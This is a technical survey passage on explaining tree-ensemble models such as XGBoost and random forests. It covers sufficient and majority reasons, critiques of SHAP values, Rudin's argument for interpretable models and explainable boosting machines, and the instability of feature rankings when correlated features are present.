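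Across 21 datasets, Ignatiev and colleagues' method took an average of 3.2 seconds to find an explanation for XGBoost models with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3 or 4, compared with 16.7 seconds for the earlier method and 10.2 for Anchor. Its longest search took 42 seconds, while the earlier method once took almost 25 minutes. Searches take longest for models with many features or classes, averaging 25 seconds on a dataset with 40 features and 11 classes.

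The reasons vary greatly in length. In the 2026 experiments with majority-vote forests, they averaged 2.1 of 21 features on thyroid data, 4 of 7 on appendicitis data and 16.8 of 41 on data about which chemicals biodegrade. Contrastive explanations were shorter, averaging 1.3, 2.4 and 4.5 features on the same datasets. Few people would find that a list of 17 features explains much, even though it guarantees the prediction.

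### Majority reasons

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proposes majority reasons, an alternative that needs no solver. A majority reason is a minimal set of features whose values force more than half of the trees, each considered separately, to vote for the predicted class. To check a tree, the program only has to test whether all the leaves that remain reachable predict that class. The algorithm starts with all the features and drops a feature whenever more than half of the trees remain forced without it. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of features times the size of the forest.

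A majority reason is always sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features. Audemard and colleagues illustrate this with three trees that identify a genus of orchids from four traits. For one orchid, fragrant flowers and a certain growth pattern are a sufficient reason, since they guarantee at least two of the three votes. Any majority reason with those two traits must also include a third, because which two trees cast the votes depends on the other traits.

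On 15 datasets, majority reasons were slightly shorter than sufficient reasons most of the time, even though every majority reason contains a sufficient one. This is probably because Audemard and colleagues tried 50 random orders for each majority reason and kept the shortest result, but used whichever sufficient reason the solver found. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is much harder. With ten minutes per row, they found it for only ten rows, all from one dataset.

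The shortest majority reason is easier to find, though still NP-hard. On images of handwritten digits with 5,000 features, the search did not finish within ten minutes. But a search stopped after ten seconds already gave much shorter reasons than ordinary sufficient reasons.

### The logical case against Shapley values

For the borrower with three late payments and an income of 60,000, path-dependent SHAP gives late payments a value of +13.75 points, even though they appear in no sufficient reason. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that such credit is misleading. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones.

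One of their examples is a function of three yes/no features, (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃). As a medical rule, it might flag adults with a positive test and children with a fever. An adult with a negative test and a fever gets no flag. The only sufficient reason for this result is being an adult with a negative test. Fever is irrelevant because it never affects an adult's result. However, if all combinations of values are equally likely, fever still has a SHAP value of +0.125, compared with −0.25 for being an adult and −0.375 for the negative test.

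Fever still ranks last here, but adding a fourth feature can change that. Suppose the rule flags adults only if two tests are both positive, and this adult tested negative on both.

| Feature | Sufficient reasons that contain it | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 of 2 | −0.333 |
| First test negative | 1 of 2 | −0.083 |
| Second test negative | 1 of 2 | −0.083 |
| Fever | None | +0.125 |

Now fever outranks both tests. Either negative test alone rules out a flag for an adult, so the two share the credit. Fever gets credit in the half of the orderings that reveal it before the patient's age group, because the patient could still be a child and knowing about the fever raises the chance of a flag by 0.25. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with this kind of misordering exist for every number of yes/no features from four upwards.

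The strength of this criticism depends on what the scores are used for. SHAP values divide the difference between this patient's output, 0, and the average, 0.375. Fever raises the expected output when the patient's age group is unknown, and its positive sign means that it counted against the prediction. But charts that rank features by absolute value hide the sign, and a patient told that the fever mattered more than the test results would be misled, since the result would be the same without a fever. The example does not show that the values are wrong as a division of the output, but it is a fair warning against using SHAP rankings to decide which features a prediction depends on.

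Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different measure, which scores features by listing all the sufficient reasons and gives zero to exactly the irrelevant ones. However, a large model can have a huge number of reasons to list. They also mention proposals to combine the two approaches, such as keeping the Shapley formula but scoring a set of features 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not. In the example, being an adult then gets 2/3, each test 1/6 and fever 0. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no version of Shapley values that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features is likely to have a fast algorithm, even for a restricted class of models that includes decision trees. TreeSHAP's speed is therefore hard to combine with the logical guarantee.

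### Long reasons

*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares sufficient reasons for random forests with Anchor's rules. Sufficient reasons were longer, averaging 18.8 conditions on census data and 38.3 on Australian credit data, compared with 3.1 and 2.5 for Anchor's rules. A condition is a single test against a cut point, so one feature can contribute several. On the census data, a sufficient reason covered 3% of the rows, while an Anchor rule covered 36%. Anchor's rules were still right about 99% of the time on both datasets.

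The sufficient reasons in this comparison came from the tool PyXAI, which Izza and colleagues left out of their own tests because it can return incorrect or redundant reasons. The comparison lists the census reasons as right 99% of the time, which suggests a problem, since a provable reason should never fail. A fault in PyXAI could explain this, as could a mismatch between majority voting and scikit-learn's averaged probabilities. Reliable reasons might be somewhat shorter, but 16.8 features on the biodegradation data is still a lot.

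The definition fixes each feature at its exact value, so it gives "income is 60,000" as a reason even when any income of 40,000 or more would suffice. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues replace exact values with intervals and look for the reason that covers the most inputs. The resulting reasons apply to more people but don't necessarily use fewer features.

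Another answer is to relax the guarantee. A probabilistic reason has to preserve the prediction for, say, 95% of the rows that match it, and *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) studies such reasons for single trees. They can leave out features that matter only in rare cases, but adding a feature to one can make the prediction less certain. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender's tree predicts repayment for 50 of the 80 borrowers (62.5%), but for only 25% of those with two or more late payments. Adding the late-payment feature therefore makes the prediction less certain for the borrower with three late payments. Adding a feature to an ordinary sufficient reason never breaks its guarantee, and the deletion algorithm relies on that. With probabilistic reasons, the algorithm can stop at a set that is not minimal.

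### Impossible rows and large ensembles

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the remaining features, so the solver may reject a good short reason because it would fail in an impossible case, such as a pregnant man. Permutation importance has a similar weakness, but the solver can be given constraints that rule out impossible combinations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* lists the ability to add constraints as an advantage of such methods. In Model A, if every patient with a fever also had a cough, fever alone would be a sufficient reason for treatment. Constraints only remove counterexamples, so every sufficient set stays sufficient, and some shorter sets become sufficient too.

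This works for strict rules, but correlated features seldom follow one. For example, most but not all people with high incomes have high credit limits. A constraint that excluded the exceptions would give shorter reasons, but the guarantee would no longer hold for those people.

Ensemble size remains the most serious practical limit. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, by Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, reports that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as trees become deeper and more numerous, and instead studies rule ensembles, which have a simpler structure. The fast running times above were measured on trees no deeper than 8, and only 3 or 4 deep for XGBoost, so they may not hold for forests grown without a depth limit. Majority reasons are probably more realistic for such forests, because computing them requires no search for counterexamples.

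## Using a readable model instead of the ensemble

Some researchers think important decisions should not depend on a model that needs a separate explanation, even a fast or short one. The best-known argument for this view is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" for a separate model that imitates the original, such as a surrogate tree. Such a model cannot match the original on every input. If it did, people could use the readable copy instead of the original. The explanation is therefore inaccurate for some people, who usually have no way to find out.

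A readable model may make the same predictions as the ensemble for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so the linear model could have given race a weight that race does not have in COMPAS.

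Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules come from CORELS, an algorithm that finds the list that minimizes training error plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, each rule must reduce training error by at least one percentage point.

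The list also has practical advantages over COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain an error. Its score also leaves out how serious the current crime was, which a judge cannot easily tell. These criticisms apply less to XGBoost in general, because anyone who owns an XGBoost model can inspect every tree. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable too if its formula were public.

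She also argues that readable models lead to better data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, with records going back to the 1890s, the choice of algorithm made at most a 1% difference. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more.

### Why a simple accurate model may exist

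Few lenders or hospitals would adopt readable models if they usually predicted much worse than ensembles. Benchmarks can measure the loss in accuracy, but Rudin also gives a theoretical reason why it should often be small. If a dataset allows many accurate models, at least one of them is probably simple.

Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes, so no model can predict perfectly. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova, Rudin and two others, argues that this noise leads analysts to simpler models. Noise makes the loss vary more from one sample to another, so a flexible model overfits more easily. Analysts see poor results on new rows and switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models performs nearly as well as the best one. This share is called the Rashomon ratio.

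The last step is to find even simpler models among the good ones. Semenova and colleagues take a complex class of models and a simple class inside it, and make two assumptions. Every good complex model f₂ has a simple model f₁ within a distance δ, and the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance. It follows that

$$\hat{L}(f_1) \le \hat{L}(f_2) + K\delta$$

so the simple model is nearly as accurate when δ is small. If the Rashomon set contains B models that are all more than 2δ apart, each has a different simple neighbor, which gives at least B simple models. A larger set therefore offers more of them.

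To show why the share of good models matters, Semenova and colleagues suppose the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% are good, 526 simple models are enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the guarantee requires 5,156.

Real ratios are far smaller. Semenova and colleagues estimated them on 38 datasets for decision trees of depth 7, and the largest were around 10⁻³⁷%. At that ratio, a random sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ models to have a 99% chance of including a good one, but with 20 features and ten cut points for each, there are fewer than 10¹⁹ trees of depth 3. Counting alone therefore cannot show that a small accurate tree exists, and the argument depends on the first assumption, that simple models lie close to the good complex ones.

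Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest that similar performance from very different algorithms may indicate a large Rashomon set. In their experiments, five algorithms always performed similarly when the set was large, but they also did so on some datasets where the measured set was small. The researchers counted a model as good if its error was within five percentage points of the best, a margin that many lenders would reject.

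Rudin's 2025 paper also limits the argument to noisy outcomes, and she does not expect it to hold to the same extent for tasks such as recognizing objects in images. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which she co-wrote, concedes that cases with an extremely small Rashomon set are easy to construct. In the theorems, "simple" refers to the size or flexibility of a class of models, not to whether people can read them.

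Rudin counts a model as readable if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which can include additive models and decision trees optimized as a whole. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he was considering only linear models and trees grown by greedy splitting.

### Explainable boosting machines

Among readable models, the closest relative of XGBoost is the explainable boosting machine. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe the version in Microsoft's open-source package of that name. For a classifier with two classes, the model is

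$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each f_j is a curve that gives a number for every value of one feature, and β₀ is a baseline. The last sum covers a few feature pairs.

The program learns the curves by boosting, but each tree may use only one feature. It fits a small tree on the first feature, then one on the second, and so on, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. Trees that use the same feature add up to a single step function, so the program can store each curve as a lookup table. To make a prediction, it looks up one value per term and adds them.

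The learning rate is very low, which keeps the order of the features from mattering. Nori and colleagues recommend 0.01 for the best results. Suppose two columns are exact copies, and each new tree removes a share of the remaining error equal to the learning rate. At 0.3, the column that goes first ends up with 59% of the effect and the other with 41%. At 0.01, each gets almost exactly half. XGBoost always takes the best split, so it could give nearly all of the effect to one column.

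After fitting the single curves, the program ranks all pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain and adds the best ones, which a reader can view as heat maps. Model A needs such a pair because it outputs 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The best sum of separate effects starts at 20, adds 20 for each symptom present and subtracts 20 for each one absent, so it gives 60 for both symptoms, 20 for one and −20 for none. Adding a pair term of +20 when the symptoms are both present or both absent, and −20 otherwise, gives the correct output for all four combinations.

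### Depth as a limit on combinations

XGBoost produces a model of the same form if its trees have a depth of 1. Any tree's output can be written as a sum over its leaves ℓ:

$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell} v_\ell \prod_{t \,\in\, \text{path to } \ell} \mathbb{1}[x \text{ passes test } t]$$

Only the leaf that the row reaches has a product of 1, so the sum equals that leaf's value v. In a depth-1 tree, each product has a single test, so the tree is a function of one feature. Suppose one tree adds 0.27 for two or more late payments and subtracts 0.27 otherwise, and a later tree adds 0.15 for five or more and subtracts 0.02 otherwise. Their sum is one curve for late payments: −0.29 for fewer than two, +0.25 for two to four and +0.42 for five or more. Adding up the trees for each feature in this way turns the whole ensemble into an additive model.

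In a tree of depth d, a path has at most d tests, so the product of those tests involves at most d features. The whole tree can use more than d features. For example, a depth-2 tree might test late payments first, then income on one side and debt on the other. Its output is a function of late payments and income plus a function of late payments and debt, with no term that combines all three. Adding more trees doesn't change this, so no term in a depth-2 XGBoost model combines more than two features.

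At XGBoost's default depth of 6, a single term can combine up to six features, which is too many to show in a curve or a heat map. With 20 features, there are 190 possible pairs but 38,760 possible sets of six. In a random forest without a depth limit, a single term can combine all the features.

### The pneumonia patients

The best-known argument for additive models comes from a mid-1990s medical project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

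Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent them home. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. They could have fixed that one problem, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, where they only had to change the weight for asthma.

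Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and fitted an additive model of the kind that InterpretML later implemented. The table had 14,199 patients and 46 features, and 1,542 patients (10.86%) had died. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 terms for pairs of features.

The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either of these two patterns. Caruana and colleagues could repair the model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the overall level of predicted risk.

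The model's predictions are easy to follow because each is a sum of log-odds terms. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If the patient's other terms sum to zero, the total is at least about −0.85, a risk of about 30% or more.

The curves also revealed oddities in the data. For 91% of patients the recorded heart rate was 0, a code for "normal" or "not measured", and no patient had a value between 40 and 120.

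Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the asthma problem, because they had received the same care as the patients in the training data. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, which only needs to predict who will die, but not for treatment decisions.

The asthma case is stronger evidence that readable models are easier to correct than that they are needed to find such patterns. A SHAP plot of a boosted ensemble would probably also have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But an ensemble has no single asthma term to delete, because its tests on asthma may be scattered over hundreds of trees and mixed with tests on other features. Even in the additive model, deleting the asthma term may not be enough, because the curve for a correlated feature such as wheezing could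 contain part of the same effect.

### What defenders of ensembles can answer

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to models that imitate the ensemble. TreeSHAP values and sufficient reasons are calculated from the ensemble itself. A proven sufficient reason is true of the ensemble without being a copy of it, because it describes only part of the ensemble's behavior.

Rudin also objects that an explanation can leave out so much that it does not show what the model is doing, and this objection does apply here. How serious it is depends on the question. An applicant who asks whether $1,000 less debt would have changed the decision needs one fact, which the ensemble can supply exactly. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and that the answer does not help anyone weigh information from outside the database. Her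 objection to incomplete explanations is stronger when a hospital is deciding whether to use a model, because the hospital needs to know much more about it.

Defenders can also point out that the curves of an additive model depend on how it was trained. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several kinds of additive model on ten datasets. One dataset was used to predict reoffending among 6,172 defendants from Broward County. An additive model made of smooth curves showed a strong effect of race. A boosting machine that always chose the best feature next showed almost none, though it was about equally accurate. The standard boosting machine, which cycles through the features, showed a clear effect. When features are correlated, a greedy search can leave race out and attribute its effect to other features.

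Chang and colleagues prefer the cycling version because it is less likely to hide a bias. But in February 2024, InterpretML made its default training partly greedy, and its *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation warns that this can change the curves. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing a feature can also change them.

A readable curve can also contain a pattern that is not in the data. In intensive care records, Chang and colleagues found that predicted risk dipped near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when they replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Caruana writes in his slides that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human decisions or policy, which seems too confident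 given this result. Smooth models can instead hide a real pattern. They blurred a real, sharp drop in risk at an oxygen reading of 332, the average used to fill in missing readings.

Pairwise terms can also be misleading. Charran (2023) warns in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* that explainable boosting machines can pick up spurious interactions with redundant features.

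Rudin's main point still holds, because a curve in an additive model shows exactly how that model decides. But these findings are a reason not to read the curve as a fact about defendants or patients. They also show a problem with her second argument. A Rashomon set large enough to contain a simple model may contain several that rely on different features, so choosing a model also means choosing the reasons for its decisions. Rudin welcomes this because experts can choose a model that makes sense to them, but a lender could also choose one whose curve for a sensitive feature happens to be flat.

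A model with a readable form can also be hard to read because it has too many terms. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days, and it had 4,456 terms. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, four of the six largest terms were counts of earlier hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. These counts overlap, so none of them means much alone. The six terms together added about 1.5 to the log-odds, out of a total increase of about 5 over the baseline. Listing only those six terms is therefore about as incomplete as charting the six largest SHAP values.

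Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box whenever a readable model performs equally well. Regulators would then have to decide whether a model with 4,456 terms counts as readable. The weaker one would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This would force them to try a readable model, whether or not the Rashomon argument holds for their data.

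## Correlated features and rankings that change on retraining

The methods so far explain one trained model, but lenders retrain their models as new loans come in, and scientists usually want to know which features matter in the data, not in one particular ensemble. When several features carry nearly the same information, retraining can change their order in the ranking while accuracy stays almost the same, so a ranking from one model may be of little lasting use.

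### Two near-identical features

Suppose the lender also records whether it sent each borrower a reminder letter. Of the 80 borrowers, 76 either had two or more late payments and got a letter, or had fewer late payments and got no letter, which gives the two features a correlation of 0.9.

| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and a letter | 38 | 29 |
| Late payments, no letter | 2 | 1 |
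| A letter, few late payments | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 38 | 10 |

XGBoost now fits one-split trees with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.3. The split on late payments still has a gain of 9.1. A split on letters, with 29 defaulters on one side and 11 on the other, has a gain of 7.4. The first tree therefore splits on late payments, which removes error that a split on letters could also have removed. In the second tree, the gains are 4.9 for late payments and 4.0 for letters. The gain for letters stays at exactly 81% of the gain for late payments in every later tree, so no tree splits on letters and their SHAP value is zero for every borrower.

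One of the four borrowers for whom the features disagree defaulted, and that borrower had late payments but no letter. If the defaulter had instead been someone with a letter and few late payments, the model would have used letters for every split, and late payments would have had a SHAP value of zero. The two models would be equally accurate and would give different predictions for only four borrowers.

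Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, call this advantage first-mover bias. Each boosted tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left, so an early choice affects all the later ones.

The bias does not always appear. Suppose each of the two small groups contained one defaulter, so that both features split the borrowers 30 to 10. The gains would tie, and XGBoost might split on late payments first. The second tree would then split on letters, with a gain of 5.3 against 4.9 for late payments, because the first tree used up more of the signal in late payments. The trees would alternate between the features, which would end up with roughly equal credit. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in the simplest form of boosting when two features are equally informative. They think three things disrupt the alternation in practice: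 cut points on continuous features, deeper trees in which the first split affects the later ones, and random feature subsampling, which can give one feature a few extra early splits by chance.

They tested this on a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the top feature's share of the group's importance kept growing. When they averaged over independently trained models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat.

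A random forest has no such chain, because its trees do not fit each other's errors. If each split considers one feature at random, about half the trees will start with late payments and half with letters. In a forest of 100 trees, the counts might be 53 and 47, and the shares get closer to equal as the forest grows. The order can still change on retraining, since the next forest's counts might be 48 and 52.

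### Testing it on artificial data

Caraker and colleagues generated tables with 5,000 rows and 50 features in 10 groups of 5. Features in different groups were independent, and the correlation within groups ranged from 0 to 0.95. The outcome was a number rather than a class, calculated as a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise, with weights from 2.0 down to 0.

At each level of correlation, they drew new data and retrained 50 times, ranking the features each time by mean absolute interventional SHAP value. Stability here means the average rank correlation between pairs of runs, where 1 means that both runs ranked the features in the same order. It therefore reflects the combined effect of new data and retraining.

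They compared four main approaches. The standard one takes the best of 30 tuned XGBoost models. Another trains one very large model of about 15,000 trees. A third averages the SHAP values of 30 models that differ only in their random seed. Their own method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 models with random settings and gives each tree only 10% to 50% of the features, so that different models rely on different members of a group of correlated features. It discards models that predict clearly worse than the best one, picks up to 30 that use the features most differently from one another, and averages their SHAP values.

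| Correlation within groups | Best tuned model | One very large model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

The gaps look small because much of the ranking is easy. Every method can separate a group with weight 2.0 from one with weight 0.3. The top of the list, which is the part people read, is less stable. At a correlation of 0.9, two runs of DASH shared 86% of their top five features on average, compared with about 55% for the tuned model.

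The very large model is weaker evidence of first-mover bias than the experiment that varied only the number of trees, because part of the large model's instability probably comes from overfitting. That model was already the least stable when the features were uncorrelated, and its prediction error at a correlation of 0.9 was 0.733, compared with 0.613 for the tuned model.

Averaging over seeds did as well as DASH here, so independent training seems to matter more than the way DASH selects its models. DASH did better than averaging over seeds when the outcome included squares, products and a sine curve. In that case, at a correlation of 0.9, its stability was 0.887, compared with 0.857 for averaging over seeds and 0.811 for the tuned model.

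Caraker and colleagues also separated the effect of the data from the effect of model choice by training all 49 combinations of seven data samples and seven model seeds, again at a correlation of 0.9. For the tuned model, the choice of model accounted for 40.6% of the variance in the importance scores and the data for 37.6%, so retraining on the same rows changed the scores about as much as collecting 5,000 new rows. With DASH, model choice accounted for 16.2% and the data for 73.6%. Averaging over models can do little to reduce the variance from the data, because all the models learn from the same rows.

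### Wisconsin breast cancer

The largest effect appeared in the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 30 features measured from images of cells. Radius, perimeter and area describe nearly the same thing, and 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. The 50 repetitions used the same rows and changed only the random seeds. The best tuned model had a stability of 0.376, so two runs often ranked the features quite differently. DASH reached 0.925, and averaging over seeds reached 0.862.

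Picking the best of 200 models instead of 30 did not improve stability, which was 0.339. Many settings predict about equally well on this data, so each search can end at a different model. The 0.376 therefore reflects changes in both the seed and the settings. A team that keeps its settings fixed would probably see a more stable ranking.

A single random forest reached 0.922, almost the same as DASH, without averaging over models. Caraker and colleagues discount this because the forest's attributions hardly responded when they removed features, scoring 0.005 on that test against 0.143 for DASH. The explanation may still be faithful, because a forest that spreads its reliance over radius, perimeter and area can predict well without any one of them. Forests can be less accurate, however. On California house prices, the forest's ranking was almost perfectly stable at 0.998, but its prediction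 error was 0.517, compared with 0.459 for the tuned XGBoost model.

The problem is smaller where few features are correlated. On the same housing data, which has eight features, DASH raised stability only from 0.969 to 0.978, and the difference was not statistically significant. On a table of 81 properties of superconducting materials, DASH raised it from 0.840 to 0.964, but simply averaging the best-scoring models gave 0.976.

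### Why no ranking can do everything

In a later paper, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no method of ranking features can avoid this problem. They consider three properties:

- A faithful ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model being explained gives j the higher score.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model.
- A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

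The theorem assumes what they call the Rashomon property. For two features in a correlated group, some model scores j higher and another model scores k higher. The proof takes four lines:

1. Let model f score j higher than k, and let model f′ score k higher than j.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j.
3. A stable ranking then puts j first for f′ as well.
4. A faithful ranking must put k first for f′, which is a contradiction.

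The researchers also proved the theorem in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof by computer. The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, so it applies to gain and permutation importance as well as SHAP values. The two versions of the lender's model are an example, since no single ranking of late payments and letters is faithful to both.

The result follows almost immediately from the assumption, because one ranking cannot match two conflicting rankings. It is more important to know how often good models rank features in conflicting orders. If two features are exactly interchangeable in the data and the training algorithm treats them alike, each order should come up half the time.

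Features in real data are rarely exact copies of each other. In the breast cancer data, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar average importance (0.940 and 0.901). Their order differed between two models 48% of the time. Mean area and mean concave points are also highly correlated (0.82), but their importance differs more, and their order changed only 2% of the time. The ranking of two features is therefore unreliable when they are highly correlated and about equally important.

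A ranking that repeats across seeds can also be misleading, because it may change when the training rows change. With no random sampling of rows or features, which is XGBoost's default, 50 models trained on the same rows with different seeds gave identical rankings. When Caraker and colleagues kept the seed fixed and gave each model a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs of features became unstable. When the models trained on the same data but sampled rows at random during training, 67 pairs became unstable.

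Switching to conditional SHAP values does not stabilize the ranking of two features that have equal effects on the outcome and equivalent causal roles, because the theorem covers that case too. It is less clear how different the effects have to be for the order to be stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, the order changes 48% of the time in one of the paper's tables and never changes in another.

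### How large the lead can get

The same paper estimates how far the first feature pulls ahead of a correlated one. If r is the correlation between them, the ratio of their importance is

$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

Caraker and colleagues reason that once the trees have used the first of two correlated features, only the part of the second that the first cannot predict is still useful. That part makes up a share 1 − r² of the second feature's variance, where r is the correlation. They assume that the T trees divide their splits between the features in the ratio 1 to 1 − r², so the first gets T/(2 − r²) splits and the second gets (1 − r²)T/(2 − r²). They also assume that importance is proportional to the number of splits, which gives the first feature 1/(1 − r²) times the importance of the second. This ratio is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 at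 0.9 and 10.3 at 0.95.

Measured ratios were much smaller. For trees with one split and a correlation of 0.9, the first feature had 1.99 times as many splits as the others, and deeper trees gave ratios between about 1.3 and 2.5. A main reason is that one split captures only part of a feature's information. Splitting a normally distributed feature at its median keeps only 2/π, or 64%, of its variance. Replacing r² with 0.6r² in the formula gives 1.9, close to the measured value for one-split trees.

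Importance is also only roughly proportional to split counts. On the breast cancer data, the importance per split typically varied between features by 35% of its average for one-split trees and by 66% at depth 6. The formula fails in the lender's example, where both versions have a correlation of 0.9 but the ratio is infinite when late payments have a slight edge and close to 1 when the features tie. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and the impossibility theorem doesn't depend on it.

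### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how often this happens in practice. They trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each dataset and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if the less common order of any such pair appeared in more than 10% of the models (at least 3 of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

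The researchers call 68% conservative because 20 models would miss about two thirds of the pairs whose true rate is exactly 10%. But one pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, and wide tables have many pairs. By the researchers' own calculation, a pair whose true rate is only 5% would cross the threshold 7.5% of the time. A table with 30 such pairs, if they were independent, would have a 90% chance of counting as unstable. The survey also gives equal weight to a swap between the top two features and a swap between two that hardly matter. It is good evidence that some correlated features often change places, but it doesn't show that two thirds of published rankings are wrong at the top.

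Feature rankings on lending data can be stable or unstable when a model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of features in 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, although three pairs were correlated. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much to the predictions.

They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related kinds of income, including salary, bonus and overtime, correlated at 0.7. Across 25 models, the main reason for refusal varied by model for 43.2% of the refused applicants. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. The simulation shows what can happen when a lender records one underlying thing in several columns, but its rate is not an estimate for real lenders.

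### Averaging over models

Averaging the SHAP values of independently trained models is the most direct remedy, because arbitrary choices that favor salary in one model and bonus in another partly cancel. Let Δ be the average difference in importance between two features and σ the standard deviation of that difference across models. To get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time, the average needs about 2.71σ²/Δ² models. That is about 25 models if Δ is a third of σ, and about 120 for worst perimeter and worst area, where Δ is only about 0.15σ.

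The breast cancer results show how slowly averaging can reduce disagreement. Single models ranked perimeter and area in different orders 45% of the time, and averages of 25 models still did so 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no disagreement for averages of 50 models, but they had trained only 50 models, so every such average probably contained the same ones, which would make disagreement impossible.

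A more basic objection is that the average doesn't describe any model in use. The same objection applied to averaging SHAP values before clustering. If the lender's deployed model ignored letters, an average over several models would still give them some credit. The average is more useful to a scientist, because it shows that a model could have relied on either feature.

Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction. They recommend keeping the deployed model and using the other models only to check its explanation. For each feature, they divide the variation in its SHAP values across models by its average importance. An important feature with a high ratio probably belongs to a correlated group, and they advise against interpreting its exact rank. This seems sensible, since the check doesn't replace the deployed model's own SHAP values.

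Their accuracy results call for similar caution. At a correlation of 0.9, the rankings from DASH had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the correct importance scores, compared with 0.978 for the tuned model. But the researchers defined the correct scores by dividing each group's importance equally among its five features. As Caraker and colleagues acknowledge, SHAP values that perfectly describe a model using only one of the five would therefore be scored as inaccurate. The stability results do not depend on this definition.

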